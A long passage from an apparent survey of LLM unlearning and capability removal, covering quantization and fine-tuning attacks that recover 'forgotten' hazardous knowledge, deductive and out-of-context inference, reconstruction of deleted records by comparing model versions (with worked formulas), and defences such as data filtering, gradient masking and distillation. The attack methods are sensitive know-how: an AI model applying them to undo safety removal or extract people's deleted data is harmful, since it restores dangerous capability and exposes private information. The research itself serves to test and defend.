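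*Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) estimates how much unlearning can change a model's weights. If a developer accepts a rise of ε in the loss on retained text and spreads the changes evenly over n weights, each weight can move by at most about √(2ε/(nF)), where F measures how sensitive the loss is to a typical weight. With ε = 0.02, F around 1 and the 8 billion weights of Llama-3.1-8B, this limit is about 0.000002. The smallest rounding gap in a common 4-bit format is about 0.00084, roughly 380 times the limit. The changes the paper measured for existing methods were 47 to 828 times smaller than the gap.

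Even so, the recovery was modest. On WMDP biology, 4-bit rounding raised the accuracy of models that had unlearned through gradient-based methods by at most 5 to 7 percentage points, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. The paper cites a much larger recovery, up to 83%, from the original work on quantization. Partial recovery may occur in part because some weights lie very close to a rounding boundary. If weights are spread evenly between boundaries, a change 47 times smaller than the gap still pushes about one weight in 47 across a boundary, and that weight then moves by a whole gap.

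Sadhu and colleagues propose a method that concentrates the changes in about 3% of the weights and makes each change large enough that it should survive rounding. Rounding then lowered biology accuracy by a further 4 points instead of raising it. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also reports less recovery at 4 bits, after adjusting about 0.1% of the weights. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) had mixed results at 4 bits. A score for knowledge of deleted news articles rose 9 points to 29, while the score for deleted books fell 5 points.

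Unlearning that survives rounding may not survive further training, however. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes a model whose accuracy on the deleted material fell from 78.9% to zero after gradient ascent. Accuracy stayed at zero when the weights were rounded to 4 bits, and when the prompt contained rephrased questions, a jailbreak or worked examples. The paper still classes this kind of forgetting as reversible, because an attacker who trains the weights further can undo it.

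### Why the changes are easy to undo

In May 2026 Xiao and colleagues proposed an explanation based on the geometry of activations. A layer's activations for one token are a list of thousands of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Over many tokens, the points spread out much more in some directions than in others. Principal component analysis finds these directions and ranks them by variance. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first few directions, called the dominant components, account for most of the variation. The many remaining directions are the minor components.

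Let h₀, hᵤ and hᵣ be a model's activations before unlearning, after unlearning and after retraining, and let vₖ be one of the directions. Xiao and colleagues measured how much of the change in that direction the retraining had reversed:

recovery in direction k = ⟨hᵤ − hᵣ, vₖ⟩ / ⟨hᵤ − h₀, vₖ⟩.

The angle brackets give the part of each change that lies along vₖ. A value of 1 means that retraining completely reversed the change, and 0 means that it left the change in place. Gradient ascent made most of its changes along the dominant components, where recovery was often above 0.9. It changed the minor components much less, but those changes mostly remained after retraining.

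A simplified model of training gives the same pattern. After T steps of retraining, recovery in direction k is about

1 − exp(−c σₖ² T),

where σₖ² is the variance in that direction and c is a constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time retraining has reversed 90% of the change in the larger component, it has reversed only about 2% of the change in the smaller one. Different texts share the dominant directions, which would also help to explain why training on some facts restores others. But the derivation treats training as nearly linear, which is only an approximation for a large model.

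Xiao and colleagues used this idea in a defence called Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which leaves out the dominant components when calculating the unlearning loss. They combined it with two existing techniques. MLP Breaking targets the parts of a model thought to store facts and pushes their outputs away from their original values. CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations) filters dominant directions out of each weight update. They used Deeb and Roger's test, which retrains the model on 80% of the facts and measures accuracy on the other 20%. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions, on which the original model scored 57.6%.

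| Method | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

MCU makes little difference on its own. CIR accounts for most of the improvement, and MCU adds a useful amount. With all three techniques, retraining leaves the model only slightly above chance, and its MMLU score drops by less than half a point. The biology results are better still, at 26.4% after retraining. When Xiao and colleagues left out random directions instead of the dominant ones, the cybersecurity score returned to 37.6%, which suggests the choice of directions matters. The results with all three techniques are among the best on a test designed to expose suppression, but Xiao and colleagues left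 rounding and jailbreaks for later work.

Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to which layers the methods change. They compared activations layer by layer and found that most methods mainly change the final layers and leave the intermediate ones much as they were. Spreading the intervention over several layers reduced recovery of the Enron details to about 30% and did less damage than RMU. They also found that unlearning a fifth of the details suppressed the rest about equally, and that fine-tuning brought both groups back to about the same level. This is consistent with the methods teaching the model a general tendency not to answer, which a small amount of training can undo.

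Siddiqui et al. found that models resisted retraining better when unlearning had moved their weights further from their original values. This may be one reason why methods that change the weights as little as possible are so easy to reverse, though a large change can also wreck a model.

### Slow recovery and no recovery

Some defences slow recovery without stopping it. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), a model that had unlearned WMDP biology through gradient ascent went from 38.9% to 61.0% in 25 training steps, close to its original 64.8%. A model treated with the paper's own method, LOCUS, reached only 44.5% after 25 steps but 58.4% after 100. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reports that an extra stage after unlearning reduced the recovery caused by training on the target material and on harmless instructions. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026)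 resisted retraining better than gradient ascent or NPO did, but not as well as the retrained reference. *BLADE* (2026) describes a method that suffered under retraining despite excellent forgetting scores, so a good score before retraining does not guarantee resistance to it.

Training on harmless text doesn't always restore everything, either. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) found that unlearned models still scored well below their original WMDP results after further training on Wikipedia text. Test scores may also exaggerate how much knowledge has returned. *Probing Knowledge Recovery in Unlearned Models* examined the recovered answers and found that only 40 to 47% seemed genuine. The rest came with contradictory reasoning or broken text, so a model that picks the right option may still offer little practical help.

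A lack of recovery is also hard to interpret, because it doesn't necessarily mean that the capability was removed. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, gave a range of unlearned Llama models the same retraining on WMDP. The RMU model regained 27 percentage points. Models treated with gradient ascent or gradient difference regained about one point at most, but they had collapsed and could no longer handle ordinary text either. Three other methods also showed almost no recovery, because they had barely changed the model. Sadhu and colleagues saw the same thing with rounding, where the methods whose effects survived it had typically lowered accuracy on hazardous questions by less than two points.

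Even if a model works normally and no longer gives the answers, a failed attempt to recover them may only mean that the attack was too weak. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a technique meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. They had to search a wider range of training settings than for other methods, but they then recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. They also warn that their test could miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, because uncovering some facts would then not help uncover the rest.

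## Recovering removed material from what remains, or from two versions of a model

Removed material can be recovered even when the deletion worked. In the steelmaker example, readers could calculate the blank cell from the other districts and the total, and a language model may likewise retain facts that together imply a deleted one. Deleting something after publication creates another risk. If the agency had first published the true total of 100 million and later reissued it without the eastern firm, as 60 million, anyone with both tables could subtract to find the firm's turnover, 40 million. Comparing versions of a model from before and after a deletion can expose the deleted data in much the same way.

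### Facts that imply other facts

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, set a stricter standard called deep unlearning, which requires that nobody can derive the deleted fact from the facts the model keeps. Let K be the facts the model knew at first, U the facts it lost, and R a set of rules for drawing conclusions. Applying the rules to the remaining facts until nothing new appears gives their deductive closure, Ω(K − U, R). Unlearning of a fact k is deep if

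k ∉ Ω(K − U, R).

In their example, a developer wants to remove a fact about an invented family from a model: Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model also contains the facts that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier. One of the rules treats a husband's child as the wife's too (which ignores stepchildren). To make the problem harder, suppose the model contains three more facts: Xavier's wife is Camila, Wyatt's sister is Ada, and Ada's mother is Camila. There are now two ways to derive the deleted fact.

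| Route | Facts needed |
|---|---|
| Through Xavier | Camila's husband is Xavier; Wyatt's father is Xavier |
| Through Ada | Ada's mother is Camila; Wyatt's sister is Ada |

The developer has to break both routes. Deleting the fact about Wyatt's father breaks the route through Xavier. Removing the marriage instead would take two deletions, because "Xavier's wife is Camila" implies "Camila's husband is Xavier". Deleting either fact about Ada breaks the other route. The smallest solution therefore deletes two facts besides the target, such as Wyatt's father and Wyatt's sister.

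Wu and colleagues search for such sets at random. Their program lists every combination of facts that implies the target and deletes one fact from each. It then treats each deleted fact as a new target, since other facts might imply it. Finally, it restores any deleted fact it can without making the original target derivable again. Repeating this with different random choices gives several sets with no unnecessary deletions. The developer can take the smallest, though the search may miss a smaller one. For more than half of the facts in their test data, the program found between 6 and 17 different sets.

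An agency faces a similar problem when it chooses cells for complementary suppression. But the agency has a complete list of its totals, and blanking one cell leaves the others unchanged. A developer has to guess which facts a model contains and what people could infer from them, and the available methods don't delete only the chosen facts.

Wu and colleagues measured this collateral damage. They taught four models, the largest with 8 billion weights, 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people. They then tried to remove one relationship at a time, using gradient ascent, NPO and two other methods. For each attempt they calculated recall, which is the share of a minimal set that the method removed (using the set with the highest share), and the share of other facts that the model kept. No method averaged 80% on both measures. Among the results with a recall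 of at least 80%, gradient ascent on Llama2-7b kept the most other facts, at 77%. Losing almost a quarter of the other facts is a large loss for removing one, and a recall of 80% is still too low, because a method that blocked every derivation would have removed at least one whole minimal set and so had a recall of 100%.

### Finding the supporting facts in a real model

Real knowledge doesn't follow a fixed list of rules. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still knows that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. From these facts, the model could make a good guess that Mount Fuji is a volcano, but it couldn't deduce it, since meteorites form craters too.

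Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, look for facts that support a target fact by questioning the model. They start from the target's subject, ask for related people and things, then ask about those, until they reach the target's object. They also decode names that appear in the model's intermediate layers but not in its answers. Another language model then checks whether each chain of facts supports the target.

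The method deletes the minimum cut, which is the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain. A fact's weight is the model's confidence in it. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 for Camila's marriage, 0.6 for Wyatt's father, 0.7 for Ada's mother and 0.8 for Wyatt's sister. The minimum cut consists of the facts about Wyatt's father and Ada's mother, with a total weight of 1.3. Standard algorithms can find a minimum cut quickly even when there are thousands of chains.

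They tested this on two recent open-weight models' knowledge of the Harry Potter novels, targeting the 100 facts with the most supporting chains. A chain scores 1 if the model now gets any fact in it wrong. Otherwise, its score is the proportional fall in the model's confidence in the chain's weakest fact. The table shows the average scores with NPO and the share of unchanged answers about nearby facts.

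| Facts unlearned | Qwen3.5-27B: chains broken | Qwen3.5-27B: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma4-31B: chains broken | Gemma4-31B: nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.79 | 89% | 0.57 | 90% |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.93 | 78% | 0.70 | 90% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.97 | 65% | 1.00 | 0% |

The minimum cut is clearly better than deleting everything, which wrecked Gemma. But it leaves many of Gemma's chains intact, partly because the search found only 1,376 valid chains in Gemma, while a map of relationships drawn from the novels yielded 2,794. The method also performs poorly on long lists of targets. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of targets on Qwen from 50 to 200, the average score across five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 to 0.73. The scores come from multiple-choice questions asked straight after unlearning, so they can't show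 whether the supporting facts are gone or only suppressed.

Unlearning the targets alone scored 0.79 on Qwen, which suggests that forgetting sometimes spreads to the supporting facts, but relying on this would be unwise. In the Enron experiments, Chen and colleagues found that forgetting spread mainly between personal details that push the weights in similar directions during training (a correlation of 0.73). Knowing who had emailed whom did not help predict the spread (−0.04). Email addresses rarely imply one another, though, so other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

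### Facts that no document contains

A model can also learn a fact that none of its training documents state. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving the distance and direction from "City 50337" to various known cities. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the distances were slightly wrong. No single statement identified the city, but anyone with a globe could find it from a few of the distances.

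The city was Paris, and four others had similar code names. When asked which city a code name stood for, the fine-tuned models were right 56% of the time on average, with none of the distances in the prompt and without writing out any reasoning. They could also use what they had inferred. When asked to choose a typical food of the hidden city, where the other options came from neighbouring countries, they gave the right answer a probability of 57%.

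There were four other tasks.

| Task | What the training documents contained | What GPT-3.5 could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | Results of flips of biased coins | Low accuracy, but 22 of 24 models leaned the right way between a 70% and an 80% chance of heads |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions | Correct definitions of most of the simplest, such as x + 14, but trouble with ones that both multiply and add |
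| Mixture of functions | Outputs of two functions, with no names to tell them apart | Which two functions they were, more often than chance but still poorly |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | An average probability of 80% for the correct value, where guessing would give 50% |

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both models. For GPT-3.5, putting up to 200 of the documents in the prompt worked less well than training on them, and failed on three of the tasks. The models therefore probably worked out the hidden facts during training rather than when answering.

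These conditions were favourable because each hidden city had about 5,000 training examples, all on one narrow subject, whereas hints about a dangerous technique would be scattered among unrelated text. Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 could make inferences complex enough to matter for safety. The best models are now far more capable, so the success rates are a poor guide to what a current model could infer.

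Later studies found related abilities. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes experiments in which models that had learned to choose the riskier of two options called themselves risky when asked. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) examines whether models use facts from earlier training to make sense of examples they see later.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

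Even if a developer removes a piece of knowledge and every hint of it from a model, a user can still supply it in the prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *UnUnlearning* that unlearning can't guarantee that a model won't do something forbidden.

They illustrate this with a model that must not reason about tigers. It has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. The developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly but can't remove "big" or "striped" without damaging what the model knows about zebras. A user then describes a big striped cat, gives it any name, and asks questions about it. The model can answer because it still has the concepts "big", "striped" and "cat". Similarly, a model that has never encountered the word "bomb" but knows chemistry might work out how to make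 one from a description of what a bomb should do.

This applies even to exact unlearning, which produces the same result as retraining without the forget set. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and answers, though they expect filters to have limits too, since a request can look harmless out of context.

Shumailov and colleagues offer an argument but no experiment, so the important question is how much the user has to supply. Removing a recipe achieves almost nothing if the user can get it back with a one-sentence description, whereas a user who must paste in the complete recipe gains little from the model. A model that reasons better needs less in the prompt, so removal should become less useful as models improve. The argument is much weaker for private data, which they explicitly leave out, because no amount of general knowledge will let a model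 derive a stranger's phone number.

### Comparing a model before and after deletion

When someone asks a company to delete their data, the company may retrain its model without that data and replace the old version. Anyone who kept the old version or its answers can compare them with the new version.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, compared a model's answers before and after a deletion to find out whether a particular person's record had been in the training data. Being in the data can itself be sensitive, for instance if the model was built from the records of patients with one disease. The attacker trains imitation models on similar data, deletes records from them, and notes how their answers change. A classifier then learns to tell the changes for deleted records from those for records that were never there. Against one decision tree,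 an ordinary attack on the original model alone was close to guessing, but the attack using both versions ranked a deleted record above one that had never been in the data 89% of the time. The attack failed when the model gave only its final decision, without probabilities, or was trained with differential privacy.

With simple models, an attacker can recover the whole record. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, show how this works for linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. Suppose three people trained for 0, 2 and 4 years after school and earn 20,000, 40,000 and 30,000 a year. In units of 10,000, the line that fits best is

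income = 2.5 + 0.25 × years.

If the third person asks for deletion, the refitted line is

income = 2 + 1 × years.

The change reveals the deleted record through the formula

C(β⁺ − β⁻) = (y − ŷ)x.

β⁺ and β⁻ are the coefficients before and after the deletion. The vector x is the deleted person's data with a 1 added for the constant term, y is their income, and ŷ is the income the new line predicts for them. The matrix C contains the sum of the squared years (20), the sum of the years (6), and the number of people (3) in the original data.

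The coefficient for years changed by −0.75 and the constant by 0.5, so the left side has the entries

20 × (−0.75) + 6 × 0.5 = −12 and 6 × (−0.75) + 3 × 0.5 = −3.

Dividing −12 by −3 gives 4 years of training. The new line predicts an income of 6 for someone with 4 years, and the −3 means that the true income is 3 lower, so this person earns 30,000.

A real attacker wouldn't have C but could estimate its proportions from public data on similar people. C's overall size cancels out in the division, although the attacker would need it to work out the income. Using income data from the American Community Survey, Bertran and colleagues recovered the deleted people's characteristics almost perfectly. An ordinary attack on one such model could barely tell who was in the data, so nearly all the risk came from the deletion. The method was less exact for other kinds of model, but it still produced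 recognisable copies of deleted images from a model with about 40,000 weights.

The attack requires the models' coefficients, and it works best when a company deletes one person's record at a time. If it deletes several together, the right side of the formula becomes a sum over all of them, and the attacker gets only a mixture of the records. The company could therefore make the attack harder by handling deletion requests in batches.

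### Extracting deleted text from language models

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, applied the same idea to language models. They fine-tuned two small models on a set of documents, then repeated the fine-tuning from the start without a tenth of them. The attacker has both versions and knows the first half of each deleted passage. To predict the next token, the attacker exaggerates the difference between the versions:

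log q = log p_after + w(log p_before − log p_after).

Here p_before and p_after are the probabilities that the old and new versions give to a token, and w is a number above 1. Suppose a deleted medical record lists asthma as the diagnosis. The old model gives "flu" a probability of 50% and "asthma" 30%, and the new one gives them 60% and 10%. With w = 2, the score for each word is p_before²/p_after, which is about 0.42 for flu and 0.9 for asthma. Asthma gets the higher score, even though each model alone gives flu the higher probability. The attack ignores tokens that have a very low probability under the old model, because exaggerating tiny probabilities produces nonsense.

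The table shows how often the attack reproduced the rest of a deleted passage exactly.

| Deleted text | Model | New version only | Old version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles | Llama2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers | Llama2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

For the news articles, most of what the attacker extracted from Llama2-7B was already available from the old version alone. An attacker who had saved a copy of the old version could extract more after the deletion, but could get very little from the new version alone. In a test with invented patient records, the attacker recovered exact matches for 14% of the records using the old version alone and 21% using both versions.

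Defences did little good. Adding unrelated text during retraining, ten times as much as had been deleted, reduced the attack's success rate only slightly. Adding noise to each training step could lower the success rate to roughly what an attacker would get from the old version alone, but the model then learned hardly anything from the documents it was supposed to keep. People who never asked for deletion may also be at risk. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) describes how changes in a model's confidence can reveal which records are still in its training data.

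This kind of attack matters much less for a dangerous capability, because someone who kept the old weights already has the capability and doesn't need to reconstruct it.

### Traces in a single version

An outsider can sometimes detect unlearning without having the old model. A model that never saw an author's biography would give an ordinary wrong answer about it, but a model that has unlearned it may respond in a noticeably odd way. The outsider could then conclude that the model was trained on the biography and that somebody wanted it removed. Blank cells in a table cause a similar problem, since they can show a reader that a count was small.

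The company may want evidence that it has honoured a deletion request. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) proposes measuring how much unlearning lowered each text's average log-probability per token. If it fell much further for the deleted texts than for the retained ones, the company can show that unlearning affected the deleted texts. An outsider can't do this calculation without the old model, so in principle the company can prove a deletion to the user without anyone else being able to detect it.

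None of the eleven methods tested made the model forget thoroughly while preserving its other knowledge and leaving no detectable traces. RMU and gradient difference made it forget thoroughly but left traces. NPO avoided the traces but damaged knowledge the model was meant to keep.

Tiwary and colleagues improved the results with a filter. The original model drafts each answer, and the system rejects any draft that unlearning made much less likely. Answers about deleted material then look more ordinary, and other answers keep the original model's quality. But the original model still contains the deleted data, so the filter only suppresses that data, and a company could use the filter only for a model it hosts itself.

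### No proof that an answer is right

Published tables give an attacker exact equations. In the census attack, a solver could prove from the tables alone that most inhabited blocks had only one possible reconstruction by age group (zero solution variability). Recovering a deleted record from linear regression comes close to this, because the formula for the record is exact and most of the error comes from estimating C.

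The evidence in a large language model is statistical. Training on a document slightly changes the probabilities of many tokens, and many different documents could have had almost the same effect. GPT-3.5 named the hidden city correctly in 56% of cases, but nothing in an answer showed whether it was right. An attacker who extracts a deleted news article needs another source to check the wording.

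The model's confidence is the nearest substitute for a proof. Wang and colleagues adjusted Qwen's probabilities to match its accuracy more closely, which reduced the average gap between them from 14 percentage points to 6. This helps an attacker decide which of many answers to trust, but it can't settle whether a particular answer is true. Ranking reconstructed census records by how often they recur is similar.

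This uncertainty partly protects private data, because an attacker who can't check a guess about somebody's health has learned less. It does little against dangerous skills, since anyone who gets a model to write an exploit can run it and see whether it works.

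## Keeping a capability from forming during training

Unlearning starts with a model that already has the capability. A developer training a new model can try to keep the capability from forming, most simply by leaving the relevant text out of the training data. If the developer finds all of that text, the result is the retrained reference itself. In practice some of the text gets through, and anyone with the weights can still train the capability into the model later.

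### Filtering documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch to see whether filtering the training data could keep them from learning hazardous biology. They used another language model to compile a list of warning terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents that accompany the WMDP test. The strong filter removed every pretraining document that contained two or more of these terms, about 8.4% of the total. In a weaker version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and cleared nearly half of them. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training did.

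A model can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second version of the test, in which the model never saw the options side by side, and checked which option it assigned the highest probability. The filtered models did no better than guessing on this version, and their general knowledge showed no clear damage.

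The team attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the same 24,453 documents for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout and lasted more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly undid those safeguards, had no effect on the filtered models' scores. We would expect this if harmless text can only bring back knowledge that is still in the weights.

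The attack was still small, taking about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could cheaply run thousands. They think good training material may be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. That cost would deter an amateur but not a government. Developers also won't always have a ready-made collection of documents to build the filter from, and without one they might miss more.

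Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. This supports the earlier argument by Shumailov and colleagues that users can supply what a model lacks, but only for the easiest case, because each abstract contained the answer. Circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's activations on the target subject, blocked these answers, but no combination of defences worked against an attacker who fine-tuned the model first and then supplied the abstract.

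The team also trained models on versions of the documents rewritten to teach false biology. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores. The team suspects that even false text about biology made the models better at guessing the answers.

Filtering seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. In other studies, models trained on text filtered for toxic content were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a few documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive.

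### Filtering single words

A document filter must keep or drop a whole page, even if only one sentence matters. Scattered sentences can be enough to teach a model something. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English pages. Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the neighbouring subject, biology. If a character in a novel inserts a catheter, their method can hide those few words from the model and keep the rest of the book.

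To label the tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into features that people can often interpret. They found about 600 features connected with medicine and used them to label a sample of text. They then trained a small classifier on that sample to label the full training data with little compute. In one version, called loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. The other version, called removal, also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

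Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They measured how much computing a model trained on unfiltered data would need to predict medical text as well as each filtered model did. Matching the largest filtered model would take about 1/7,000 of the computing used to train it when tokens had been removed, and about 1/30 when documents had been removed. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one incorrectly described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

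They then fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-weight models on medical papers until each matched an unfiltered model at predicting medical text. For comparison, they included a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that pushes activations on the target text towards a random vector. Undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, undoing loss masking took 3 times as many, and undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many. Document filtering's advantage over unlearning was therefore much smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*. The factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model learned in pretraining, not how much harder the model is to teach.

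Filtering may leave a model unable to recognise the questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more of the other questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the models learn to distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. If so, a developer who removed two subjects would find it hard to make the model treat them differently. Consistent with this, the filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease.

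### Training a part of the model to delete

Both kinds of filter depend on good labels, because a model can learn from whatever the filter misses. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, use a method called selective gradient masking, which copes better with missing labels. It keeps the target text in the training data but steers what the model learns from it into a small set of reserved weights. Training then depends on how the developer has labelled each text:

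| Label | What happens during training |
|---|---|
| Target subject | Only the reserved weights change |
| Safe | The reserved weights are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them |
| None | The whole model trains as usual |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The method can handle unlabelled target text because the reserved weights soon specialise in the subject. After that, even unlabelled text on the subject changes them much more than other text does.

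Shilov and colleagues tested this on a model with 64 million weights, trained on simple stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on the English stories plus 965,000 Spanish tokens. In effect, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the model, whereas a filter that missed the same text would have let all of it through. Leakage fell as the models grew, but the largest model in this test had 64 million weights.

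They also trained a model with 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. They compared masking to two filters. The weak filter dropped the biology articles, and the strict filter also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology articles as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

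| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Masking was as hard to undo as the strict filter and preserved more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects, but it made training less efficient, by the equivalent of about 5% of the computing. Some of its resistance to being undone may come from the model being slightly weaker in general. Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with a weakly filtered one that they had stopped training early to match its general ability, and the difference in resistance disappeared in the later stages of fine-tuning.

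A developer could use masking to get two models from one training run, keeping the reserved weights for trusted users and deleting them for everyone else. A thief who copied the second model would not get the reserved weights. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offer a similar choice, but copying Fable 5 would also give a thief the blocked capability.

### Copying a model's answers into a fresh one

A developer who already has a finished model can use distillation, in which a new model, the student, learns to give the same probabilities as an existing one, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, began with an experiment that shows why a fresh student helps. They trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages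 until their outputs were almost identical, and did the same with a student that started from random weights.

Neither model's outputs now showed any knowledge of Korean. But when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned them on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned it quickly, while the fresh student learned about as slowly as the English-only model. The same happened with models that were supposed to add and subtract but not multiply or divide. A model can therefore give the same answers as the retrained reference and still have the capability in its weights, which is why the exact definition of unlearning compares the weights.

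In real use there is no English-only model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues applied an ordinary unlearning method to the bilingual model and distilled the result into a fresh student. The student copied the teacher's apparent ignorance of Korean but not the Korean still hidden in the teacher's weights, and in some cases it was almost as hard to retrain as a model trained on filtered data. In the arithmetic test, the student of a poor teacher was easier to retrain than the students of better ones. That teacher, treated with RMU, got only 62% of addition and subtraction problems right and still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems.

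Training a fresh student costs a lot, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the teacher. Each weight w becomes

(1 − α)w + αβN,

where N is random noise of the size normally used to start training, and α and β set the amount of damage. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gains noise at 6% of the normal size. Distillation then repairs the damage. A higher α makes the capability harder to restore but the repair more expensive. At its strongest, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80% of the computing. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

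The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google. The method slowed the recovery of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, but it lowered scores on MMLU, the general knowledge exam, by about 4.9% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the short repair stage, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

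### Training against a subject

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used some of the discarded text as negative examples. Like Rathi and Radford, they targeted medicine. They ranked documents by medical content and removed the top fifth of the training data, measured in tokens. After every 50 steps of ordinary training on the rest, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them. Gradient ascent often severely damages a finished model, but the ordinary training between ascent steps limits the damage.

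They then fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many million tokens this took for four model sizes.

| Method | 113 million weights | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
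| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| DETER | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER required 20 times as much fine-tuning as document filtering alone, with little loss of general ability. Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression and heavier token filtering for the largest models, and trained each model only once, which makes the trend across sizes less certain. In a longer attack, DETER lost its lead over token filtering on medical exam questions.

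None of these defences would stop a determined attacker. A hundred thousand tokens is about 75,000 words, or one short novel, and 2.09 million is about 20 such novels. PubMed contains far more text.

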